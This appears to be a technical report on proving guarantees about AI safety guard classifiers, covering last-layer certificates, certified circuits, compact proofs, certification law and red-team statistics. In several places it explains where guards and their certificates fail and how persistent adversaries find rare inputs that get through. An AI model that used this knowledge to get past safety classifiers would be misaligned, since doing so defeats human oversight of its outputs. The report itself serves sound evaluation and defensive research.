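In one box for the example probe, the first number runs from 1.2 to 2.0 and the second from 0.2 to 1.0. The first weight is positive and the second negative, so the worst corner is (1.2, 1.0). Its raw score is 2.4 − 1 − 1 = 0.4, which the sigmoid turns into about 0.60. This is above a threshold of 0.5, so the box passes.

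Now suppose we add one more harmful text, with activation (0.9, 0.3). Its raw score is 0.5, so the probe flags it correctly. But the box's first coordinate now starts at 0.9, and its worst corner is (0.9, 1.0), with a raw score of −0.2 and a final score of about 0.45. The box fails even though the probe flags every text used to build it. The corner combines the first coordinate of one text with the second coordinate of another, and there may be no text that has both. Only a small triangle, about 1% of the box's area, scores below the threshold.

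Kezins and colleagues rotate their boxes to fit the activations more tightly, a technique from earlier work by Casadio's group. Suppose all the harmful activations lay on the diagonal line from (1.2, 0.2) to (2.0, 1.0). The ordinary box around them would be the one we started with, and most of it would be empty. A box rotated to follow the diagonal would shrink to the line itself, raising the lowest score in the box from 0.60 to 0.77. The rotation adds no error because applying it to both the activations and the weights leaves every score unchanged.

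### Whether a counterexample corresponds to a text

A box contains infinitely many points, but prompts up to a given length can produce only finitely many of them. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) calls the points that no prompt can produce "holes" and proves, under assumptions that real models probably meet, that steering a model almost always moves its activations into them. The theorem is about steering, but a corner of the box assembled from several texts is also very likely to be a hole.

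The counterexample could still matter. The score changes gradually across the box, so any real text whose activations are close enough to the corner would also score below the threshold. We would need to know whether harmful texts ever produce activations in the failing part of the box, and the proof doesn't establish this.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that in standard models of the GPT type, different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token, so in principle that activation identifies its prompt. Kezins and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they say it is "fundamentally impossible" to turn a counterexample back into text because one activation compresses the whole prompt. In practice, the recovery algorithm in the 2025 paper needs the activations at every token, and efficient recovery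 from the last one is left to future work. If the counterexample is a hole, no prompt produces it, so there is none to recover.

### A probability instead of a worst case

In a box, the most extreme corner counts as much as the middle, where most of the activations lie. For their second method, Kezins and colleagues instead fit a *Gaussian distribution*, a many-dimensional bell curve, to the harmful activations and compute how much of the distribution lies above the threshold.

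A weighted sum of Gaussian numbers is itself Gaussian, so the calculation needs only the mean and variance of the raw score. Suppose the harmful activations in the two-number example have a mean of (1.5, 0.5) and variances of 0.16 and 0.09, and that the two numbers vary independently. Then

mean of z = 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5

variance of z = 2² × 0.16 + (−1)² × 0.09 = 0.73

The standard deviation is about 0.85. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to z = 0, which is 1.76 standard deviations below the mean, so the probability of firing is about 96%. At a threshold of 0.9, the probability would be 21%.

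The probability also depends on the assumption that the two numbers are independent. A correlation of 0.8 between them would raise the probability at the 0.5 threshold to 99%, and a correlation of −0.8 would lower it to 92%. Kezins and colleagues estimate the correlations for their smaller models but ignore them for the largest, because estimating them all would take far more than 10,000 texts. Where one bell curve is too simple, they fit several and take a weighted average of the results.

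This certificate describes the fitted distribution, so it can be no more accurate than the fit. For BERT, the paper used a single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix, which gives the same answer as a Gaussian fitted directly to the raw scores of the 10,000 harmful texts. An engineer could instead count how many of those texts score above the threshold, which requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

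### Results for three toxicity classifiers

Kezins and colleagues trained guard models based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They built the regions from 10,000 texts labelled harmful in ToxiGen, a public collection of toxic and harmless statements about groups of people. They ran each classifier on 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts to measure its ordinary performance and set two thresholds. The optimal threshold gives the best balance between catching harmful texts and passing harmless ones. The pessimistic threshold is low enough to catch all 100 harmful texts.

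| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.956 | 0.823 | 0.994 |
| Boxes, at either threshold | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| **Optimal threshold** | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Harmful test texts caught | 86% | 85% | 100% |
| Harmless test texts flagged | 6% | 25% | 3% |
| Gaussian coverage | 55% | 90% | 80% |
| **Pessimistic threshold** | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Harmless test texts flagged | 59% | 83% | 3% |
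| Gaussian coverage | 100% | 98% | 80% |
| **Lowest score among the 10,000 harmful texts** | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

No classifier passed the box test, even when Kezins and colleagues divided the harmful activations into clusters and drew a smaller box around each. Gaussian coverage, the share of the fitted distribution above the threshold, varied widely. Lowering BERT's threshold raised its coverage from 55% to 100%, but BERT then flagged 59 of the 100 harmless texts.

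Gaussian coverage also poorly predicts how many harmful texts a classifier catches. At the optimal threshold, BERT caught 86% of the harmful test texts with a coverage of 55%, and Llama caught all 100 with a coverage of 80%. The test texts may have been easier than the 10,000 used to build the regions, or the bell curves may fit badly. BERT's coverage of 100% can't be true of the known texts, since at least one of them scores 0.070, which is below even the pessimistic threshold.

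Kezins and colleagues also measured how well the boxes represent harmful texts in general, by building them from 9,900 harmful texts and testing them on 100 others. Llama's single box captured only 23% of the new harmful activations, while GPT-2's captured 83%, even though Llama had the highest AUROC of the three models (0.9937). They conclude that Llama's representations of harm are spread over a much larger and more scattered region, and that this may partly explain why it classifies so well.

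Some of the difference may come from the number of dimensions. On any one coordinate, a new text from the same source has about a 2 in 9,901 chance of falling outside the range of the other 9,900. GPT-2's activations have 768 coordinates and Llama's have 4,096. If the coordinates varied independently, we would expect about 86% of new texts to fall inside GPT-2's box and 44% inside Llama's. The 86% nearly matches the GPT-2 result, and the 44% accounts for much of Llama's low result without assuming that Llama represents harm differently.

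### Why the boxes failed

The lowest scores in the table show why the single boxes failed. Llama's classifier gave one known harmful text a score of 0.003, against a threshold of 0.80. That text's activation was used to define the box, so it lies inside, and the lowest score in the box can't be above 0.003. Running the classifier on the 10,000 texts and looking for a miss would have been enough to predict the failure. The same check is not enough for the clustered boxes, because the clustering method can leave out unusual texts, so a misclassified text may lie outside all of them.

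Kezins and colleagues argue that the misclassified texts support their result by showing that the failures reflect real mistakes and are not just a product of empty corners. The classifiers do make real mistakes, but ordinary testing had already found them, and the box revealed no new ones.

The boxes could also have failed because of empty corners, where no real texts lie, even if the classifier made no mistakes. Suppose each of 4,096 coordinates contributes between −0.009 and 0.011 to the raw score, spread evenly and independently. The raw scores of real texts would cluster around 4.1, with a standard deviation of about 0.4, so the classifier would almost never miss. But the worst corner of the box, where every coordinate takes its worst value, would score −36.9. Rotation doesn't solve this, because real texts almost never take the worst value on thousands of coordinates at once, even when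 the coordinates are uncorrelated.

A more informative experiment would remove the misclassified texts and build the boxes from the rest. If those boxes passed, the original failures would have come from the known mistakes. If they still failed, we would have to find out whether any real text comes near the failing corners. A tighter, more irregular shape would contain less empty space, but Kezins and colleagues note that the simple proof would no longer apply to it.

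### What a passing box would guarantee

If Llama's box had passed, the classifier would be certain to flag any text whose final activation falls inside it. The certificate would not cover the 77 of 100 new harmful texts that fell outside. Whether a harmful text falls inside the box depends on all the layers before the last, which the proof does not examine. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge this and call a fuller analysis of the whole network an open problem. They left those layers out to make the check exact and fast, even for a model with 8 billion parameters.

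A box can also contain texts that the classifier should pass. GPT-2's single box had a precision of only 56%, so it contained many harmless activations. A certificate for that box would have guaranteed a false alarm on every harmless activation in it.

In these experiments, "harmful" means similar to the texts in the sample. ToxiGen is about insults to groups of people, so the boxes don't cover weapons or self-harm. Kezins and colleagues reply that a broader sample would give broader coverage. It would, but each new kind of harm stretches a single box, which may then take in more harmless texts and more empty space.

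The labels also matter. In one exchange that the classifiers missed, the user's message is a string of insults about women, and the model's reply is a harmless remark about news articles. A guard that judges the whole exchange should probably flag it, but one that judges only the reply should not. The classifiers were also trained on a different dataset, AEGIS 2.0, which may define harm differently.

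## Mathematical guarantees for circuits and for whole networks

Researchers have tried two kinds of proof that cover more of a network than its last layer. One is to prove that a circuit, the set of components proposed as the mechanism of a behaviour, matches the network it came from. The other is to prove how well the network performs, using an explanation of the network to shorten the proof.

### Proving that a circuit agrees with its network

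Researchers usually test a circuit on a sample of inputs. They fix everything outside the circuit at constant values, often zero, and check that the output stays close to the full network's. A circuit can pass on every sampled input and still fail on one that differs from them imperceptibly. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore replace the sample with a proof. If f_G(z) is the network's output on an input z and f_C(z) is the circuit's, they call the circuit *input-robust* when

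|f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every z within distance ε of the chosen inputs

To check this, they join a copy of the circuit to the network so that both read the same input. They give the combined network to a verifier, a program that tries to prove a property for every input in a region. To find a circuit, they start with the whole network and consider one component at a time, dropping it if the verifier can prove that the remaining components would still agree with the network and keeping it otherwise.

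The tests used four small image networks. The components were neurons in the network for handwritten digits and filters (small pattern detectors that scan the image) in the other three. Each circuit had to match its network around three test images that the network handled well. The table compares this search with an ordinary search that checks only the images themselves.

| Task | Components in the network | Size of ordinary circuit | Ordinary circuits that agree throughout the region | Size of proved circuit | Time per proved circuit |
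|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Everyday objects | 72 | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

All the proved circuits agree with their networks throughout the region, and on average they have at most about three more components than the circuits from the ordinary search. The ordinary search takes less than a second, but most of its circuits disagree with their networks somewhere in the region.

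For digits and everyday objects, the certificate allows the circuit's raw score for the correct class to differ from the network's by up to 2 and ignores the scores for the other classes, so a certified circuit could still name the wrong digit. Hadad and colleagues also tried a different condition on the digits, which required the circuit to keep half of the network's lead for the winning class over the runner-up. This was easier to meet. The proved circuits shrank to 12.0 neurons on average, and 73% of the ordinary circuits, which averaged 5.2 neurons, met the condition throughout the region.

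A larger region makes the explanation less useful. When the radius for the digits rose from 0.01 to 0.05, the guarantee covered more inputs, but the average proved circuit grew from 15.8 of the network's 31 neurons to 28.8, which is almost the entire network.

Fixing the components outside the circuit at constant values is another weakness, because a real input may never set them all to zero. A *patching-robust* circuit must stay within δ of the network's output for any values of the outside components that some input in the region can produce. Circuits found by the usual methods, which fix the outside components at zero or at their averages, passed this test in 33% to 63% of cases. The proof-based search again found circuits of similar size that always passed.

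### Four grades of minimality

A small circuit is easier to read, but "as small as possible" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades, using a toy network that takes two bits, x₁ and x₂, and returns x₂. It has six components and combines them by XOR, so two equal components cancel out:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₆ = 0

| Grade | Requirement | Example |
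|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks the circuit | All six |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | v₁ |

(The paper's own example of the first grade is v₁ to v₅, but removing any one of those five breaks the circuit, so that set is locally minimal too.)

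Someone reading the locally minimal circuit would think x₁ mattered, although v₂ and v₃ only cancel each other. The last two circuits are more troubling because both match the network on every possible input, yet one copies x₂ and the other computes it from two different signals. Certifying that a circuit matches the network on every input therefore doesn't rule out other circuits that fit the same behaviour.

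Stronger guarantees of minimality require more calls to the verifier. For a network of 72 filters, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about 7 calls. Trying to remove each filter once takes 72 calls. Repeating that pass until no more filters can be removed guarantees local minimality and takes up to 2,628 calls.

A single pass is enough for subset-minimality if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. The toy network doesn't meet this condition, because v₁ works alone but stops working when v₂ is added. Hadad and colleagues prove that the condition holds if the certification covers inputs and patched values together, the patching region includes the input region, and any mixture of component values taken from different inputs in the patching region also occurs on some single input there. Most networks will not meet the last requirement, because later layers compute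 their values from earlier ones, so a mixture from two inputs will not occur on any one input.

To look for the smallest circuit, they search for small groups of components whose removal breaks the agreement. Under the same condition, every working circuit must contain at least one member of each group, which gives a lower limit on its size. In some runs on digits, the circuit from the single pass was exactly this size.

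### Circuits that survive a change of examples

The circuit a researcher finds also depends on the examples chosen for the search. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by certifying the outcome of the search.

Suppose we have 50 requests for help in harming an animal and want to find the part of a guard model that detects them. With the settings Anani and colleagues use for images, we would drop each request with a probability of 60%, run any circuit-finding method on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. The method certifies a component as in the circuit if it appears in more than 95% of the results, and as out if it is missing from more than 95%. Undecided components are left out of the final circuit. A statistical test on the counts keeps the chance of any wrong certification to 0.1%.

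Now suppose a colleague replaces one of the 50 requests. In 60% of runs, random deletion would have removed that request anyway, so those runs come out as before. Only the other 40% can change. A component that had more than 95% of the votes therefore keeps more than 55%, which is still a majority. After two replacements, only 36% of runs are sure to be unaffected, and the component's share could fall to 31%. The certificate therefore covers one edit, which may be an addition, a removal or a replacement. In general it covers r edits, where r is the largest whole number with

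pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ

Here p is the probability of deletion and τ is the required share of the votes.

Anani and colleagues prove only that such edits cannot switch a component from certified in to certified out, or the reverse. This is weaker than their description of the certified circuit as provably unchanged. A component whose share drops to 55% keeps its majority but no longer reaches 95%, so a new search on the edited examples could leave it undecided.

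The method never analyses the network's computations, so it works on much larger networks than a verifier can handle. Anani and colleagues applied it to the image classifier ResNet-101 and to GPT-2 Small, where they considered 32,491 connections. By reusing calculations between runs, they certified a ResNet circuit in 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 second for a single ordinary search. On three language tasks, including picking the right name to complete a sentence, the certified circuits kept 100% accuracy with 38% to 75% fewer connections than the ordinary ones.

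The image results look even better, but we should be suspicious of them. Each circuit represents one class, such as crocodiles. On ordinary photographs, the full network was right 78% of the time, ordinary circuits 83% and certified circuits 95%. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because they fool image classifiers, the full network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%.

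Anani and colleagues interpret this as evidence that certification removes misleading cues. In the circuit for digital watches, for example, the undecided neurons mostly responded to hands and wrists. But they tested the crocodile circuit only on crocodiles, so a circuit that labelled every input "crocodile" would score 100%. A faithful account of the network should also fail where the network fails. If the network uses wrists to recognise watches, a circuit without them is a worse explanation of the network, even though it may detect watches better.

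The largest certificates are also poor evidence that a circuit is specific to its task. In the language experiments, they cover up to 59 edits to a set of 100 prompts, which requires deleting 99% of the prompts in each run. That leaves one prompt on average and, if the runs follow the formula exactly, none in about 37% of them. With the same search settings, a search with no prompts has to return the same circuit for every task, so no component could be certified at this level as part of the circuit for one task and not for another.

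### Certified circuits in an unsafe classifier

A guard might flag every request containing the word "poison" and pass everything else. Its circuit might be a few components that detect the word and raise the score. This circuit could match the guard throughout a region around any request, and it could stay the same after many changes to the examples, as long as most of them contained the word. Both certificates would be valid, but the guard would still flag a request for help from an owner whose dog has eaten rat poison, and it would miss a request for help drowning a dog.

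Hadad and colleagues compare a circuit with its network, and Anani and colleagues compare the results of a search on different sets of examples, so neither certificate checks the network's answers against the correct ones. Deleting examples at random can't expose a shortcut that nearly all of them share. It may also hide a fault that affects only some requests, because the components responsible would appear in some runs and not in others, and the method would leave them out of the certified circuit, which then couldn't explain those mistakes.

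A certificate of agreement could still be useful evidence against a guard. If a researcher found that the circuit behind a verdict was only a word detector, the guard's developer might reply that the circuit was an artefact of the inputs tested. The researcher could rebut this with a proof covering a whole region of inputs, but such proofs are currently possible only for small image networks. For text, the researcher would also have to choose a region that represents real requests, a difficulty that also limits certificates for the last layer.

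### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use an explanation to prove something about the network itself. They look for a number b such that

average score of the network over all inputs ≥ b

The score can be any exactly defined measure, and they use accuracy. For a small enough task, running the network on every input gives the average score. This counts as a proof, but a very long one. They ask whether someone who understands the network can prove a useful bound on that average with much less computation.

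The study trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each has one layer, one attention head, no MLP block and about 8,300 parameters. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the output. Each increase of 1 multiplies a number's weight by about 3.4. If the list contains 30 and 31 and nothing else close, 31 gets about 77% of the attention and the network's highest score. A number ten smaller than another gets about 230,000 times less attention. The order of the numbers and the path that bypasses the attention head hardly matter.

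| Proof | Accuracy proved | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ (about 2 million) |

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ lists, nearly 17 million of them, and uses no understanding of the network.

The cubic proof relies on the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. In the list 12, 50, 30, 41, the largest number is 50 and the last, at the position from which the network answers, is 41. Gross and colleagues prove that if the network is right on all the simpler lists made from 50, 41 and at most one of the other numbers, such as 12, 50, 12, 41 and 30, 50, 30, 41, then it is also right on the original. The number of cases to check is therefore on the order of 64³ instead of 64⁴. The accuracy the proof guarantees is about 4.6 percentage points below the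 network's actual accuracy, because the proof counts a list as wrong whenever the network fails on one of its simpler lists, even if the network gets the original right.

To avoid checking every combination of three numbers, the sub-cubic proof groups together all the numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst case for what the head copies from them. This loosens the bound only slightly, because the head attends to those numbers very little. The proof also has to bound different parts of the network separately, which loosens the bound more.

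Finding the minimum of each part of a network separately can weaken the guarantee, and Gross and colleagues recover some of what is lost. As an invented example, suppose two parts of a network both depend on a number y. When y is small, part A contributes 10 and part B contributes 0. When y is large, A contributes 0 and B contributes 10. B also varies by up to 1 either way, depending on another number. The total is never below 9, but the separate minimums are 0 for A and −1 for B, so they prove only that the total is at least −1. This bound is too low because it lets y be large for A and small for B at the same time. If we first move B's average for each value of y into A, then A is always 10 and what remains of B is never below −1, so we get 9 again. In the experiment, this method raised the proved accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same number of operations. It requires knowing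 which parts of the network vary with which inputs.

Such a proof holds even if the explanation is wrong or incomplete, although the bound is then low, possibly close to zero. It holds because the proof in effect gives the unexplained parts of the network whatever values would do the most damage, whereas an ordinary test of a circuit uses zeros or averages. This is the only method in this report that makes a guarantee from an explanation without requiring anyone to trust the explanation.

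The proof can also be reused, because its mathematical argument applies to any network with this architecture and only the computation has to run again on new weights. Gross and colleagues ran their strategies on all 151 networks and tested the approach on 604 more with lists of varying lengths. Reuse would be a great advantage for a developer who retrains a classifier every few months, although the bound could become much weaker if retraining changed the mechanism.

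Proofs can also get shorter without any understanding of the network. Some verifiers write out a proof that a separate program can check, and these proofs tend to be extremely large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes how to remove steps that the conclusion doesn't need, which shortens the proofs by 37% to 82% on average without changing the guarantee. Going from brute force to the cubic proof cuts the number of operations far more, by a factor of about four million, but gives a weaker bound.

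Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. The shorter proofs generally left less of the network's behaviour unexplained. Among proofs of similar length, bounds tended to be tighter for networks that matched the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using such proofs to evaluate explanations, since an accurate explanation should give a tight bound and a simple one should give a short proof. This may be the most practical use of the approach now. A researcher with two rival explanations of the same small network could turn both into proofs and compare them.

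However, the proof for the number task relies on two conditions that a guard model does not meet. It needs an exact definition of the right answer, but no formula determines whether a request is harmful. It also treats every list of numbers as equally likely. Almost every random list of words is gibberish, so a bound on a guard's accuracy over all such lists would be useless.

### How small errors ruin a bound

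Even with a perfect specification, a worst-case proof has trouble with the parts of a network that nobody can explain. Suppose an explanation accounts for a guard's score except for 100 small errors, each of which adds or subtracts 0.1. In the worst case they all push the same way and add up to 10. If their signs are independent and random, they mostly cancel, and the typical total is

0.1 × √100 = 1

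Suppose a harmful request scores 2 above the threshold according to the explanation. If the errors are random, they push the score below the threshold only about 2% of the time. But a worst-case proof has to allow for a drop of 10, so it can't show that the guard will flag the request.

Errors can also grow with depth, as interval bounds do. If each layer can at most double the error from the previous layer, an error could grow by a factor of about four billion over the 32 layers of Llama Guard 3 8B. The errors may hardly grow in practice, but a guarantee requires proving that they don't.

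Gross and colleagues ran into this problem in a single-layer network. The table that determines how much attention each number gets is the product of several matrices. One simple pattern accounts for almost all of it, and the next strongest is about 600 times weaker. When they replaced three of the matrices with simple approximations, the error in each was small. But when they assumed that the three errors combined in the worst possible way, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy bound useless. They could avoid this by multiplying the matrices in full, but a short proof is meant to save that work.

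They suspect that in many networks there is no short, understandable reason why the errors don't build up. If so, better explanations won't be enough, because the part that weakens the bound has no structure to explain.

### How far compact proofs have got

Later work has extended the approach to new tasks more than to larger networks. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied compact proofs to networks that compute group operations, such as working out the result of rearranging a set of objects in one way and then another. *Evaluating Explanations* also lists further work in the same line by Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

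*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) brings the approach closer to the tools researchers use on language models. A *crosscoder* is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes the activations of several layers with one shared set of features. The proof works through the layers one at a time and bounds how far the final activation reconstructed from the features can be from the real one. It holds however the features were found, so it doesn't need to include the crosscoder's encoder. Like the guarantees for circuits, this one covers the explanation, not the network's accuracy. The bound carries errors from one layer to the next, so they can accumulate here too.

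The hardest tasks for which this line of work guarantees whole-network accuracy are finding the largest of a few numbers and computing group operations. The transformers in the number task are about a million times smaller than Llama Guard 3 8B. For proofs about circuits, the largest network is an image network with 72 filters. *Certified Circuits* handles GPT-2 Small and ResNet-101, but only because it certifies the search for circuits, not what the network computes.

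### Estimates in place of worst cases

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst-case bound with a well-founded estimate of the typical case. For the 100 errors above, this would mean assuming they are independent unless someone finds a reason to think otherwise, which would give an estimated total of about 1. If someone then found that 30 of them always move together, the estimate would rise to about 3, and a margin of 2 would no longer look safe.

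The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work on compact proofs, has developed this idea furthest. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for estimating a network's average output from its weights, without running it on any inputs. The method starts with inputs that follow a bell curve and works out how each layer changes the distribution.

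For example, a neuron might compute z = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and set negative results to zero. If x₁ and x₂ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then z also has mean 0, and its variance is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The standard formula for a normal distribution then gives the neuron's average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. If we instead estimated this average from 100 random samples, we would typically be off by about 0.06.

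The neuron's output no longer follows a bell curve, which makes the next layer harder to analyze. The method therefore tracks *cumulants*, numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first is the mean, the second covers variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. Tracking more of them gives a better estimate but takes more computation.

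On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the best versions of the method beat random sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Their advantage grew as the estimated event became rarer, which is the most interesting result for safety. If a guard missed one harmful request in a million, an evaluator would have to try about a million harmful requests to see one miss, whereas a calculation from the weights might estimate the rate directly.

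That use is still far off. The networks in these experiments were untrained, with random weights. Training creates structure in the weights, so errors that cancel in a random network may reinforce one another in a trained one. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues also need an exact mathematical description of the inputs. They mention board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments as areas where one might exist. Nobody has such a description of the requests people send to a chatbot.

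An estimate also lacks the main advantage of a proof, which holds even if the unexplained parts of the network behave as badly as they can. This may be acceptable for ordinary traffic, because there is little reason to expect a guard's errors to all push in the same direction. But someone trying to get past the guard will keep changing a request until it gets through, and may find one of the rare inputs on which they do.

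## What a certifying body asks for and what interpretability can supply

A proof about a circuit or a last layer helps certify a classifier only if it meets one of the certifying body's requirements. Current rules mostly require test results and a controlled development process. Some also require an explanation, though seldom one of the network's internal workings. A guard model is unlikely to be subject to any rule that requires a proof.

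### The EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 turns some ethical principles into binding duties for *high-risk* systems, as *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. The main technical duty is in Article 15, which requires these systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their life (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). The European Commission's non-binding summary, *Article 15*, adds that providers must declare a system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Providers must also take measures against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err.

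Article 15 doesn't set a number for "appropriate" and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide, turns the duty into yes-or-no checks, such as whether the provider has documented the system's error rates and limits and recorded tests under difficult conditions. A provider could pass both checks with a poor classifier, so someone still has to judge whether the documented error rate is acceptable.

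The Act requires explanations, but not of a network's internals. Under Article 13, a system must be transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use that output appropriately. Article 86 gives people affected by certain important decisions a right to learn the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A guard that reports a score, a category of harm and its known error rates might well satisfy Article 13 even if no one has traced its circuits.

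Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, which checks the system against these requirements. Providers carry it out themselves for most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring. For products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, providers follow the procedure in those laws, which often involves an independent assessor. Some of those laws let a manufacturer skip the independent assessor, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, allows this only if the manufacturer has applied official standards or specifications covering all the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems.

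Those standards are late, so the amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, postpones the high-risk requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

The high-risk rules probably won't apply to most chatbot guards. The amended definition of a *safety component* includes any component intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, which seems to cover a guard that blocks instructions for making nerve agents. But to count as high-risk, the component must also belong to a regulated product that needs third-party assessment, or to a listed use such as running a water supply. Chatbots built on the most capable general-purpose models are subject to other requirements, including adversarial testing and the reduction of large-scale risks.

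A new prohibition that affects guards more directly bans systems that foreseeably generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The European Union names content classification and filtering among the possible safeguards. Adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of such output, even when users try to get around them. The provider therefore needs evidence that the safeguards work. A measured failure rate seems the most natural kind, although the law sets no limit on that rate.

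Retraining can also require a new conformity assessment. Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs one after a substantial modification, unless the provider planned the change and documented it in the first assessment. A developer who retrains a guard every two months would need to describe in advance what retraining may alter.

### Aviation and functional safety standards

Aviation has its own regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), and most of the AI Act doesn't apply to aircraft directly. But those who write aviation rules for AI safety components must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*).

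EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. Its central idea is *learning assurance*, which means documented control over a model's data, training and verification. The developer defines the conditions in which the system will operate, shows that the data cover them, and gives quantified bounds on how much worse the model may do on new data. EASA also asks for explanations that help engineers and accident investigators understand the model's behaviour, and for explanations that pilots and controllers can act on during a flight.

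Outside aviation, the general standard for electronic safety systems is IEC 61508. It sets targets for how often a safety function may fail. For a function that rarely operates, such as an emergency shutdown, the second of the standard's four levels allows failure on 0.1% to 1% of demands. Engineers can estimate such rates for hardware that wears out. Software faults are present from the start, so for software the standard prescribes development and verification methods. Formal proof is one of the methods it recommends at higher levels.

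ISO and IEC, which publish most international technical standards, have issued several documents that bear on AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) discusses the use of AI in safety functions and treats explainability and robustness as relevant properties, but it is a technical report and sets no requirements. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) describes how to assess a neural network's robustness with formal methods. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists it among the standards that inform the company's approach. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 applies to the organisation and does not certify the error rate of any one model.

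| | Explanation | Measured failure rate | Proof | Controlled process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Enough to interpret and use the output | Yes, with no fixed limit | No | Yes |
| EASA's 2024 concept paper | Yes, for engineers and for users | Yes, with bounds for new data | Optional | Yes |
| IEC 61508 | No | Targets, mainly for hardware | Recommended at higher levels | Yes |
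| ISO/IEC 42001 | No fixed form | No fixed rate | No | Yes |

### What a clean test proves

A measured failure rate is always an estimate from a sample. Suppose a guard has a true failure rate p, and an evaluator gives it n harmful requests drawn independently from the same source. The chance that it catches all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate reasonably compatible with a clean result, we set this chance to 5%:

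(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 clean trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 0.1%. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than 5% of such tests would come out clean. The limit rises quickly once failures appear:

| Misses in 3,000 trials | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.16% |
| 2 | 0.21% |
| 5 | 0.35% |

Testing cannot practically establish very low failure rates. Showing that a rate is below one in a million takes 3 million trials without a failure. For failures that would destroy an airliner, aviation's target is about one per billion flight hours, and showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion hours, or more than 340,000 years. This is a large part of why aviation depends so heavily on controlled design and development.

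The calculation is also valid only if the graders notice every failure. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 0.2%. The developer must also have tested only one guard, once. Suppose a developer trains 20 guards, each with a true failure rate of 0.1%, and tests each on 3,000 fresh requests. The chance that at least one has no failures in its test is about 64%, and reporting only that guard's test would make it look better than it is.

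### Why red-team attempts don't count as independent trials

Red-teamers often try many variations of one idea. For example, 3,000 attempts might consist of 30 ideas with 100 rewordings each. If a guard treats all rewordings of an idea alike, the evaluator has effectively run 30 trials. Finding no failures then supports an upper limit of about 10% on the failure rate, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent trials would support. In practice, guards treat rewordings only partly alike, so the limit is between these two figures, but the number of attempts alone isn't enough to calculate it.

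Testers also change their approach after a refusal, so their attempts aren't independent. Once an attack succeeds, they or anyone they tell can use it again. Anthropic's testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. If those attempts had been independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 2.4 per 100,000, but that limit would be a poor guide to how often someone who already knew the attack would succeed.

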